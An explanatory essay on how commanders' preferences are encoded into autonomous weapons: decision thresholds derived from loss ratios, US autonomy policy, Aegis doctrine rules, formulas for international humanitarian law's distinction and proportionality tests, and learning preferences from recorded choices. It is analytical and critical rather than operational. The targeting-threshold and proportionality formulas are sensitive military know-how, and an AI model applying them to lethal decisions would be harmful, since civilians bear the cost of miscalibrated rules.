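# Encoding human preferences in autonomous weapons and delegated decision rules over time

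## What it means to give a weapon its instructions in advance

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its behavior depends on instructions people gave it earlier about where to patrol, what to treat as a target, and how much certainty to require before firing. Those instructions may take effect hours or months after they were written, when the people who wrote them may be unreachable or may have changed their minds. The subject therefore belongs partly to military doctrine and law, and partly to the study of how people make decisions in advance.

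Suppose that at 07:00 a naval commander approves the rules for an armed drone that will guard ships in an anchorage. Until 20:00, the drone must attack any contact inside the patrol area whose probability of being hostile is above 0.90, and keep watching every other contact. The drone takes off at noon, and its radio link fails at 16:00. At 18:30, in failing light, its sensors detect a small boat heading for the ships with no lights and no identification signal. Its software estimates a 0.92 probability that the boat is hostile, so the drone attacks. It does so without any new human decision, carrying out a choice the commander made eleven and a half hours earlier, before anyone had seen the boat.

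An instruction like this is a delegated decision rule, which someone sets in advance and which determines what a system will do in a given situation without anyone deciding at the time. The 0.90 is its decision threshold, the probability of hostility above which the drone attacks. The specification is the set of rules, limits, weights or examples that stand in for what a commander wants.

### The weapon and its orders

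The phrase "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" comes from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons and who must approve them. The Department of Defense, now the Department of War, first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The department counts a weapon as autonomous even if it is "operator-supervised", meaning that a person watches it and can call off its attacks. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Under the 2023 text, one particular flotilla of enemy vessels is a specific target group, but a model or general class of vessel is not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, rates this as the revision's most significant clarification. The anchorage drone is autonomous because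 its commander chose a class of contact and a stretch of water, not this particular boat.

The revision also added geographic limits to the existing time limits. A system must complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. But the wording leaves open whether a drone out of contact should follow the intentions held at 07:00 or those held at 18:30.

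International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the American definition should cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone or munition. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, so the 2023 wording may already have been replaced.

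The instructions for such a weapon begin as orders for people. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. In the anchorage, it might read, "No hostile craft reaches the ships before they sail at 20:00." Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a force may fire. They might allow fire on hostile craft inside the anchorage, but never close to the town quay. The drone's delegated decision rule is narrower than either, because it contains only the parts of both that somebody has turned into conditions software can check.

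Two principles of international humanitarian law apply regardless of the orders given. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Under this principle, the drone may fire on the boat if the people aboard are attackers, but not if they are a fishing crew.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military gain the attacker anticipates. Sinking a hostile boat alongside a crowded ferry may fail that test. The military gain also changes over time, since stopping one boat matters a great deal while the ships lie at anchor and much less once they have sailed. The human rights expert in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights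 Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* describes the two principles as duties of "military actors", who include the people who write a drone's rules in advance.

### Preference, intention, rule and belief

Discussions of autonomous weapons tend to run four things together under the phrase "what the commander wants".

| | What it is | In the anchorage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | What the commander values, and how much | Hitting a harmless boat is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through |
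| Intention | What the commander means to achieve | No hostile craft reaches the ships before 20:00 |
| Rule | What to do in which circumstances | Inside the area, before 20:00, attack above 0.90 |
| Belief | What a person or a program takes to be true | This boat is hostile with probability 0.92 |

The threshold follows from the preference. Suppose letting a hostile boat through counts as a loss of 1, and attacking a harmless boat counts as a loss of 9. If the probability that a boat is hostile is 0.90, attacking has an expected loss of 0.10 × 9 = 0.90 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, so 0.90 is the threshold. At 0.92, the expected loss is 0.72 for attacking and 0.92 for holding fire, so the drone attacks.

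Suppose that by 18:30 the commander wants the drone to hold fire. The reason could be news that the local fishing fleet has put to sea. That news changes a belief, because an unlit boat is now less likely to be hostile. The right probability might be 0.70, but 0.90 is still the right threshold. Or the commander may have learned nothing new about the boat but become less willing to risk killing a harmless crew, so that the weights are now 19 to 1 and the break-even point is 0.95. If the drone still uses the 0.90 threshold, an accurate estimate of 0.92 leads to an attack that the commander does not want. Better sensors or fresher data would help with the fishing fleet but not with the change in weights.

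Following the rule can also produce an unintended outcome. A hostile boat that scores 0.88 passes unharmed under the rule and may reach the ships. The calculation also doesn't replace the law. Distinction is a prohibition, so a commander cannot justify violating it by assigning the violation a numerical weight.

### Prediction and judgment

US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Economics offers a narrower sense of "judgment" that is easier to work with. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data are the information received about the world, and prediction fills in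 what is missing from them. Judgment is "the specification of payoffs", which means deciding what is valuable and what is worth risking. Action carries out the choice. In the anchorage, the camera image and the radar track are data, 0.92 is a prediction, the weights of 9 and 1 are judgment, and the shot is the action.

Machine learning has made prediction much easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this increases demand for judgment, because the two are used together. A drone that can classify every boat in a bay produces probabilities, but somebody has to decide how bad each possible error would be before those probabilities can lead to an action. In war, they argue, this means setting objectives and limits, including rules of engagement, which are matters of political preference and moral value where AI is of little help. Directive 3000.09 also relies on a judgment that no classifier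 can make. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly not as never engaging, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

People often have to supply this judgment in advance, for two reasons. The first, which Goldfarb and Lindsay give, is that one judgment can cover many cases if someone can define precisely the conditions for each action. This appeals to an organisation's leaders because one senior officer can decide in a morning what many juniors would otherwise decide separately. The second is that a drone may lose its radio link, so it needs its instructions on board at take-off. Deciding in advance suits some problems better than others. Goldfarb and Lindsay draw a comparison with medicine, where some diagnoses point to one clear treatment that a developer could write into the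 software. The right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient, so someone has to judge each case as it arises.

They expect automation to do well where data are plentiful and the judgment is well defined, as in logistics. They expect it to be risky where the judgment is well defined but data are sparse, and their example of the risk is targeting error. The anchorage drone at dusk fits this second category at best. A threshold of 0.90 makes the judgment look well defined, but it is still a hard judgment if the commander wrote the number down without thinking about fishing crews.

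The core of this argument is nearly true by definition, because a probability does not include the value of the outcomes. The further claim, that machines will be little help with judgment, is an empirical claim from 2020 and more likely to be wrong. A model can learn to predict what a given commander would choose, which turns some judgment into prediction, although people would still have to decide whose choices to copy and when to stop copying them. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) adds that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. Some of the judgment the drone needs will also not exist yet at 07:00 if the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne is right that goals emerge in action.

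### What a subordinate does with an order

Commanders had to lead troops they could not supervise long before drones existed. In the nineteenth century, distances and speeds grew until Prussian generals could no longer direct a battle from the centre, so they began giving subordinates a purpose and letting them choose the method. NATO calls the modern form mission command and describes it as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which recounts this history, finds that description rather empty, since subordinates also do the executing in the Russian system of detailed central orders. It argues that in mission command, properly understood, only the intent comes from the centre, and subordinates decide as well as act. The paper follows the account of the American air force colonel John Boyd,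 who thought of mission command as a contract in which the subordinate undertakes to serve the superior's intent and the superior leaves wide freedom in how to do it. Boyd thought the secret of the German system lay in what the two sides leave unsaid.

A machine has trouble with what an order leaves unsaid. A lieutenant in a patrol boat, with the same orders as the drone and the same dead radio, can't ask her commander, but she can hail the other boat and question it. If the ships she was protecting have sailed early, she can infer that the order no longer serves its purpose, even though no clause covers the case. She may interpret "attack" as a shot across the bow, fairly confident that her commander would accept that. If she sees children on the deck, she can refuse to attack, and the law expects her to.

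The drone can do such things only so far as somebody has provided for them. Its designers can include a referral condition, which requires the drone to stop and ask a human, but it then needs another rule for what to do if the link is down and no answer comes. They can have it hold fire over an empty anchorage, but only if they think of that case beforehand. Military doctrine also fails to provide for armed robots, according to a paper by the security specialist Robert Bunker that the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA) summarises. No military theorist had such machines in mind, so mission command is "solely focused on humans waging war". Bunker wants a full review of how the doctrine would apply to machines.

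In one respect, a commander has tighter central control over a drone out of contact than any Prussian general had over a lieutenant, even though the drone looks like the extreme case of delegation. The commander fixed both its objective and its method at 07:00, and nobody further down the chain of command can adjust either.

The lieutenant can fail too. People misread orders and break laws, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* rightly calls misalignment a human problem before it is a machine problem. A frightened officer with a fast boat closing on her may open fire when she is only about 50% sure of the threat, while the drone will keep to its 0.90 threshold, for better or worse.

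### Weapons that already act on preset rules

The established examples come from ship and air defence. Scharre notes that the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot missile defence system both have modes with varying degrees of autonomy. They have these modes because missiles in a saturation attack can arrive faster than a crew can approve shots one at a time. US policy allows operator-supervised systems to defend bases and crewed platforms in this way, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. An operator can still stop these systems, whereas the commander of the anchorage drone cannot stop it after 16:00.

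Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike, come closer to the invented case. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that Russia's V2U reportedly selects and engages targets without an operator, and CSIS calls it fully autonomous. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande also maintain that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". The two claims may be compatible, because Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a machine takes a goal and works out the route, the navigation, the target and the manner of the strike by itself. A weapon can select and engage targets without doing all of that.

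Most drones in Ukraine are far from either description. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and most of them depend on a continuous link to a pilot, without which they fall out of the sky or drift off course. However, automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine there, and a drone would need both to finish an attack after jamming has cut off its pilot. CSIS gives no count of attacks that end this way. If the pilot had already picked the target, such a drone would be semi-autonomous in American terms, much like a homing missile. In the last seconds of flight it would be following a person's choice of one particular target, whereas the anchorage drone follows a choice of a whole class of targets made nearly half a day earlier.

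The Pentagon's direction is less clear. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Aegis and Patriot have autonomous modes, so that statement is true only if "AI" excludes older, hand-programmed fire control, which is probably how the official meant it.

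Militaries are under pressure to store more choices in advance, partly because of labour. CSIS counts three to six people behind each first-person-view drone that hits its target. The technical step may be small in some cases. Tan reports that only policy keeps some weapons capable of full autonomy in semi-autonomous use. A change of orders, with no new hardware, could therefore be enough to let them choose targets under rules set that morning or the year before.

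## Writing a commander's wishes as rules, limits and weights

A change of orders can widen what a weapon may attack only after somebody has put the orders into a form that software can apply. Some forms leave the machine almost nothing to work out, and others leave it a great deal. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on controlling unmanned military vehicles, lists five of them, based on the ways people have long delegated work to one another. In Miller's account, a supervisor who delegates stays responsible for the result but gives up some authority over how to reach it, and the two sides need a shared language for tasks, goals and limits. Roughly in order of how much they leave to the machine, the five are:

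| What the commander enters | In the anchorage | What the drone must then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan | Fly this circuit at this height and photograph every boat that crosses it | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| A requirement | Hail every contact before attacking it | Do so as part of any course of action, or report that it can't |
| A prohibition | Never fire close to the town quay | Avoid doing so if possible, and report if not |
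| A goal | Keep hostile craft away from the ships until 20:00 | Achieve this by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A value statement | Hitting a harmless boat is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through | Choose the action that scores best |

The first four come with a duty to report failure, which the anchorage drone can't fulfil once its radio link is down. Miller's "if possible" wording for prohibitions is also too weak for a weapon, because the legal prohibition on attacking civilians has no such exception.

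### Plans, limits and goals

Miller and his colleagues built a prototype called Playbook for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. An operator picks a mission such as "airfield denial" and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software fills in the take-off, the route and the attack, or reports that the plan won't work, for example because the target is out of fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. A commander can therefore leave many decisions to the machine by entering little more than the plan's title. A fully detailed plan leaves the machine very little to decide, and it typically fails by completing every step without achieving its purpose, as when a drone flies its circuit perfectly but a boat gets in behind it.

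Given a list of requirements and prohibitions, the software looks for an action that satisfies all of them. A person can check the list line by line, but may not notice what its author left out. Two limits may also conflict. If the drone must photograph a boat's deck before firing but must stay out of the only airspace from which it could take the photo, it has no permitted way to attack.

Limits work best where the surroundings already separate targets from everything else. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo at any hostile submarine it detected. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because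 there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. He adds that American autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything that isn't in it. A Soviet submarine has a distinctive sound, but a hostile small boat, which a library for the anchorage would need to include, may look exactly like a fishing boat.

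A commander who sets a goal also leaves the choice of method to the software. The software has to predict the result of each possible action and search for one that brings about the desired state. It can fail by finding a method the commander never thought to forbid, such as sinking the first boat in a narrow channel, which might keep every other boat away from the ships. Miller's prototypes handled plans and requirements, and he thought the design could handle goals and prohibitions too, with modest changes.

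### Value statements

When commanders have to give instructions well before they know what will happen, Miller suggests that they state how good or bad various outcomes would be and let the software compare them. He calls a set of these statements a policy.

His example is about radio bandwidth, where the stakes are lower than in targeting but the mechanism is the same. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but give 0.8 to a particular reconnaissance unit's request for weather data from a particular satellite. The software checks each request against the commander's statements, from the most specific to the least, and uses the first one that matches. If the general statement about weather came first, the reconnaissance unit's request would get 0.2 and the more specific statement would never take effect.

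The commander's superiors have policies too. In one of Miller's examples, a local commander gives a request an importance of 0.9. The next officer up gives it 0.5, with a setting that replaces the subordinate's value. The officer above that gives it 0.7, with a setting that averages the two values, so the request ends up at 0.6, which none of the three officers chose. A similar calculation could combine the wishes of the anchorage commander and a fleet commander, but somebody would first have to decide whether the fleet commander's value acts as a floor, a ceiling or one part of an average.

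Miller thinks specific instructions usually bring a commander closer to the desired result, and that value statements should remain available for unfamiliar situations. This seems right as a design principle, although his evidence is thin. He had built only parts of the scheme, in separate systems, and had not rigorously tested whether people perform better with it.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

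The Aegis combat system, which navies have used for decades, follows explicit rules called "doctrine". The word usually means the principles by which a military fights, but on an Aegis ship it also means something closer to a short computer program. In general terms, a doctrine statement pairs a description of a contact, which may include its position, speed and identity, with an automatic response, which may be to label the contact, alert the crew or begin an engagement. A US Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes a function of this kind, through which people insert doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

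The crew therefore enters the conditions and responses, and decides which statements to switch on, before the missiles arrive. The computer compares each radar contact with the active statements and carries out the matching response. The crew can take back control quickly, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

Rules of this sort suit air defence at sea because few harmless things fly fast and low towards a warship. An engineer can also easily find out afterwards which condition a contact met. But the rules depend on the system identifying the contact correctly. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, killing its crew. The battery's automation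 had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot was right to treat such missiles as targets, but it had mistaken a friendly aircraft for one. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft should have prevented the mistake, but it worked badly, as many training exercises had already shown. The battery needed human approval to fire, and its operator accepted the classification.

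CNAS is more worried about the same fault occurring in many weapons at once. Thousands of human crews are very unlikely to make an identical mistake at the same time, but autonomous weapons with identical software could. If the anchorage commander's rule went to forty drones, an error in its description of a hostile boat would go to all of them.

### Turning weights into a threshold

Unlike a doctrine statement, a threshold can show why its author chose one condition over another, if the author derives it from the losses the commander wants to avoid.

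Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, B the loss from sparing a hostile contact, and C the loss from attacking a harmless one. Assume that the right choice costs nothing. An attack is a mistake only if the contact is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Holding fire is a mistake only if the contact is hostile, so its expected loss is p × B. Attacking is the better choice when

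(1 − p) × C < p × B, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

With C = 9 and B = 1, this gives the drone's threshold of 0.90. If a more cautious commander sets C at 20 and leaves B at 1, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.952, and the drone no longer attacks a boat that it rates at 0.92. If the same commander then raises B to 50 because one of the ships is carrying hundreds of evacuees, the threshold falls to 20/70, or about 0.286. The commander has encoded only the ratio between the two losses, since doubling both would leave the threshold unchanged. These numbers are all invented.

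A commander who picks the threshold directly can easily misjudge the ratio of C to B that it implies, which is t / (1 − t) for a threshold of t. A small increase in the threshold, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the ratio from 9 to 99. A commander who chose 0.99 because it sounded responsible might not agree that hitting one harmless boat is as bad as letting 99 hostile ones through.

The case with B = 50 has a more serious problem, because the drone would attack a boat rated at 0.30, which is more likely than not to be harmless. That is hard to reconcile with the legal duty to verify that a target is military. A large enough B will always push the threshold below any level a lawyer would accept, so the weights need to be combined with a prohibition, such as a minimum probability for any attack, however much is at stake. In Miller's terms, this combines a value statement with a limit.

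The formula also assumes that p is accurate. If only 80 of every 100 boats that the drone rates at 0.92 are really hostile, attacking one has an expected loss of 0.20 × 9 = 1.8, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.80. The drone would attack when it should hold fire, even though its weights are correct. The formula further assumes that an attack always stops a hostile boat. If an attack succeeds only 70% of the time, it prevents only 70% of the loss B, and the threshold rises to 9 / (0.7 + 9), or about 0.928. At 0.92 the drone should then hold fire, although the commander's preferences have not changed.

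Finally, the formula compares only two actions. Suppose the drone could fly closer and find out for certain what the boat is, for an expected loss of 0.1. That is far below the 0.72 for attacking straight away. A lieutenant would probably think of taking a closer look, but the drone can choose to do so only if someone has included it among the options.

### Encoding a commander's style

Two commanders with the same goals and information may choose differently because one tolerates more risk. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes an early attempt to encode that difference. JWARS, the Joint Warfare System, was an American military simulation that controlled no real weapons. It could be used to test doctrine, but doctrine often allows several responses to the same situation. Picking one at random would have made a simulated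 commander cautious in one decision and reckless in the next. The team therefore left the doctrine unchanged and modeled the commander applying it.

Its prototype began with a commander's scores on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which places people on four scales, such as thinking versus feeling. Rules turned the scores into attitudes. For example, one rule gave commanders on the "feeling" side a benevolent attitude towards others. Other rules linked attitudes to outcomes, so that a benevolent commander was dissatisfied with a course of action that caused many friendly casualties. The program then looked ahead, somewhat as a chess program does, playing out combinations of attacking, defending and withdrawing. It scored the results partly by the commander's satisfaction and partly by factors such as the chance of reaching the objective. Personality also affected how the program chose when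 results were uncertain, for example by aiming for the best possible outcome or avoiding the worst.

The rules used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An attacker who approaches diagonally is partly making a frontal assault and partly a flank assault, so the rules for both apply to some degree. This lets a programmer keep the rules close to the wording of written doctrine. Fuzzy rules can also produce an answer even when they contradict one another. That is convenient in a simulation, but in a weapon it could hide a contradiction that the commander ought to resolve.

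Changing the simulated commander's personality changed his behaviour. With a stronger force, an introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging commander typically attacked at once, while an extroverted, sensing, feeling and perceiving one spent longer preparing. With a weaker force, the first type stayed until casualties forced him out, while the second withdrew to save his force. These results are evidence that the program followed its rules, but not that real officers with those scores behave this way. Vakas and colleagues called their rules notional and expected to need several years to collect credible data.

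They also planned a version that would have confused preferences with beliefs. If a commander wanted above all to avoid losses, it would have raised the estimated likelihood of bad outcomes. In the anchorage, this would be like raising a boat's probability of being hostile from 0.88 to 0.92 because the commander feared for the ships, when the commander really wanted a lower threshold. The drone might attack either way, but someone who later examined the records would find what looked like a sensor reading and have no reason to ask whether the commander had been too willing to fire.

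### Writing the legal tests as formulas

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch a system that would itself carry out all the legal tests of targeting. The software would list the possible attacks, each with its own target, weapon and timing. It would predict the results of each attack and their probabilities, then score those results on values such as military advantage and civilian lives. The scores would come from a model trained on human ratings, so that part is a learned preference. Explicit rules would remove any attack that broke a treaty, fell short of the commander's goals or failed a legal test. The software would rank the remaining attacks by military advantage.

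The purpose of this split is transparency. Neural networks may be the only practical way to interpret a battlefield, but people can't easily inspect how they reach a result. Under this design, a lawyer could at least read the legal tests and see which one an attack had failed.

The proportionality test divides the expected harm to civilians by the expected military advantage and allows the attack only if the ratio is no higher than a fixed limit. The ratio rises, as it should, when the expected harm grows or the advantage shrinks. Suppose the limit is 0.5, stopping the boat is worth 10, and the expected harm to civilians nearby is 3. The ratio is 0.3, so the attack passes. If a ferry comes alongside and the expected harm rises to 8, the ratio is 0.8 and the attack fails. It also fails if the ferry stays away but the ships have already sailed, because the advantage is then only 2 and the ratio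 is 1.5.

The usual objection is that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Cherry and Johnson, who were military lawyers at the US Naval War College when they wrote *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe the judgment as "subjective and contextual" and difficult even for experienced commanders. Kwik and colleagues concede that human commanders don't put a number on either side. They propose having people rate example outcomes, but the problem remains. If the raters used a scale for harm that ran to 20 instead of 10, every ratio would double, and a limit of 0.5 would no longer mean the same thing. Together, the raters and whoever sets the limit would decide how many civilian lives a given military advantage is worth, perhaps years before a commander used the weapon.

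Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders make the same comparison without any unit. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes arguments that treat being human as essential, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding. Cherry and Johnson cite a similar view, that nobody should ask more of machines than of the people for whom the law was written. This is a good answer to the claim that encoding proportionality is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between 0.5 and 0.6.

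The formulas also show how easily a law's meaning can change when it is written as code. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires an attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues write this as a rule that compares two targets. It selects the first if the advantages are similar and the first involves less harm, and otherwise selects the second. But "otherwise" includes cases in which the advantages are not similar, so the rule, taken literally, could select the second target even if it offered less advantage and endangered more civilians. An engineer would probably notice and correct this error.

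Their rule for minimising harm has a subtler flaw. It selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which may not be the option with the least harm. Suppose gunfire has an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 5, while a missile has an expected harm of 1.8 and an advantage of 10. The ratios are 0.20 and 0.18, so the rule selects the missile, even though its expected harm is almost twice as high. That choice might be lawful, since commanders may consider whether a gentler method would still work, but the formula compares harm per unit of advantage instead of checking whether gunfire is feasible.

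Kwik and colleagues present the design as an exploration and do not claim that anyone could build it today. Cherry and Johnson prefer to keep the decision with people, citing the Pentagon's law of war manual, which holds that the duties bind persons and not weapons. In their view, a commander judges proportionality beforehand and sends the weapon only where civilians are few or where precautions can protect them. Their examples are the open ocean and empty deserts. This approach seems harder to apply in an anchorage with a ferry and a fishing fleet, where the harm from an attack depends on who is nearby at the time.

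### Synthesized Command and Control

More recently, Annett and Giordano (2026) proposed in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article published in Breaking Defense in May, that designers build human preferences, including the commander's intent, into the algorithm from the start, so that they shape all of a system's behaviour. They reasonably object that by the time a strike reaches a person for approval, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving that person only a few options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software useful.

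Annett and Giordano's model borrows from signal processing. An equaliser turns the bass (slow vibrations) and treble (fast vibrations) in a recording up or down. The model similarly describes a system's activity as a function of frequency, A(f). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), determines how strongly each frequency comes through, depending on the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and current conditions. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the system's actual behaviour. In the anchorage, W(f) might keep "No hostile craft reaches the ships before they sail at 20:00" at full strength and turn down sudden changes of target.

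It is hard to tell what anyone would measure. An engineer can calculate the frequencies in a drone's flight path, but a commander's intent has no frequency until somebody invents a way to assign one. The article also gives S(f) two meanings. In the text, it is the behaviour that results after weighting, but in the diagram's caption it stands for supervisory constraints, which would be an input to the calculation.

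Speed of change is also a poor guide to importance. Children appearing on the boat's deck at 18:31 would be a sudden local event, and it should override nearly everything else. A ceasefire at 18:00 would be a sudden change to an instruction that the model treats as slow and stable. Annett and Giordano allow W(f) to strengthen or weaken fast reactions, depending on context. But somebody has to specify when it should do each, and those specifications would look much like the if-then rules of a doctrine statement.

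The 2026 article refers only to design, configuration and accountability structures when it discusses who sets the weights. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) was more specific about an earlier version of the model. System architects would encode the basic logic, operational commanders would define the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors would stay in contact and be able to override the system. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't settle what happens when an architect's logic conflicts with a commander's boundary. It also gives no protection in the anchorage after 16:00, when no supervisor can reach the drone.

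Annett and Giordano make commanders responsible for "validation mechanisms" but don't describe one. Testers could check the drone's 0.90 threshold by counting how many of the boats scored above it turn out to be hostile and by asking the commander about the ratio of 9 to 1. W(f) has no obvious equivalent check, because the article doesn't explain what observation would show that a weight was too high. The article reports no experiment, simulation or worked example, though their group is working on applying fuzzy logic to the model. For now, the model is a way of talking about control and isn't detailed enough for an engineer to build a weapon from it.

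The article also misdescribes the policy it wants to improve on, presenting Directive 3000.09 as a formal requirement for human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and think tanks often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. Work agrees that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, or to watch and be able to intervene. The directive does require human judgment, but a commander could arguably exercise it at 07:00, when approving the rules.

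Annett and Giordano's position has also changed. In September 2025 they wanted immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designated or engaged a target, and accepted the delay this would cause. They also wrote that the ability to assess proportionality exists "solely within human reasoning". Less than eight months later, they called the demand for human approval of lethal force an answer "as obvious as it is wrong". If they were right about proportionality in 2025, W(f) cannot contain it, and a person still has to judge any attack that puts civilians at risk. The later article doesn't mention the earlier view or explain what changed.

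## Learning preferences from examples and from written orders

Rules, limits and weights all require a commander to state preferences in advance, in terms that software can apply. A commander who can't say how much worse it is to hit a harmless boat than to miss a hostile one may still know what to do about a particular boat. Software can infer the commander's preferences from choices like that. It can also use a language model to interpret an order written in ordinary English. Neither method requires the commander to write a formula, but both make it harder to see what the machine is acting on.

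### From recorded choices to a reward function

A reward function gives every outcome a score, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected score. The commander's losses of 9 and 1 are a small reward function with the signs reversed.

To learn one from choices, an engineer begins by showing the commander a series of contacts and recording whether he or she would attack each one. The engineer then decides which features of a contact might matter. Here the only feature is p, the probability that the contact is hostile, though a realistic list would include the distance to the quay and the time left before the ships sail. Next comes an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. A common one is that people usually pick the better action but make more mistakes when the two are close. If B is the loss from sparing a hostile contact and C the loss from attacking a harmless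 one, then

probability of attacking = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (p × B − (1 − p) × C))).

The inner bracket is the expected loss of holding fire minus the expected loss of attacking. β measures the commander's consistency. At 0 the commander is equally likely to choose either action, and at very high values the commander almost always chooses the one with the lower expected loss. A computer then tries many values for the losses and keeps the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

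Suppose the commander held fire at 0.40, held fire at 0.85 and attacked at 0.95. With B fixed at 1 and β at 5, a C of 9 gives the three choices probabilities of about 1.00, 0.92 and 0.92, so the whole record has a probability of 0.85. If C is 2, the commander would almost certainly have attacked at 0.85, and the probability of the record falls to about 0.06, so the data strongly favour 9 over 2. But if C is 19, the record still has a probability of about 0.50. The three choices make it unlikely that the commander is reckless, but they barely distinguish a threshold of 0.90 (C = 9) from one of 0.95 (C = 19), and these thresholds lead to opposite decisions about a boat rated at 0.92.

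Computer scientists call this approach inverse reinforcement learning because it works from behaviour back to a reward function, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Pavaloiu and Kose (2017), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, credit Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 2010 textbook with proposing it as a way for robots to acquire moral conduct, and warn that a machine taught this way can also pick up hidden biases. Inverse reward design, which dates from 2017, applies similar reasoning to a written specification, treating it as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations the author had in mind. If the commander chose 0.90 while thinking of fast attack craft, the number is weaker evidence about what to do with a fishing fleet.

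### One record fits several preferences

If a commander holds fire at 0.40, their threshold could be anywhere above 0.40. A commander who would attack at 0.45 leaves the same record as one who would never attack. In terms of losses, C could be anything from two-thirds of B upwards.

Some questions are much more informative than others. If an engineer knows only that the threshold lies between 0.40 and 1.00 and always asks about the midpoint of what remains, six consistent answers will narrow the range to less than 0.01. A log of real patrols would be far less useful than its size suggests, because most boats in an anchorage are plainly harmless and everyone would leave them alone.

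More answers of this kind would not resolve other ambiguities. Suppose the display shows 0.93 and the commander holds fire. The commander's threshold may be higher than 0.93, or the commander may distrust the display and think 0.80 is closer. The log is the same either way, but a better sensor would change the choice only in the second case. Similarly, a commander who never fires near the town quay may be obeying a prohibition or may put a high value on the people there. A drone that learned the high value instead of the prohibition would fire near the quay if the stakes were high enough. In the formula, doubling both losses and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the fit can't distinguish strong preferences and careless choices from mild preferences and careful ones.

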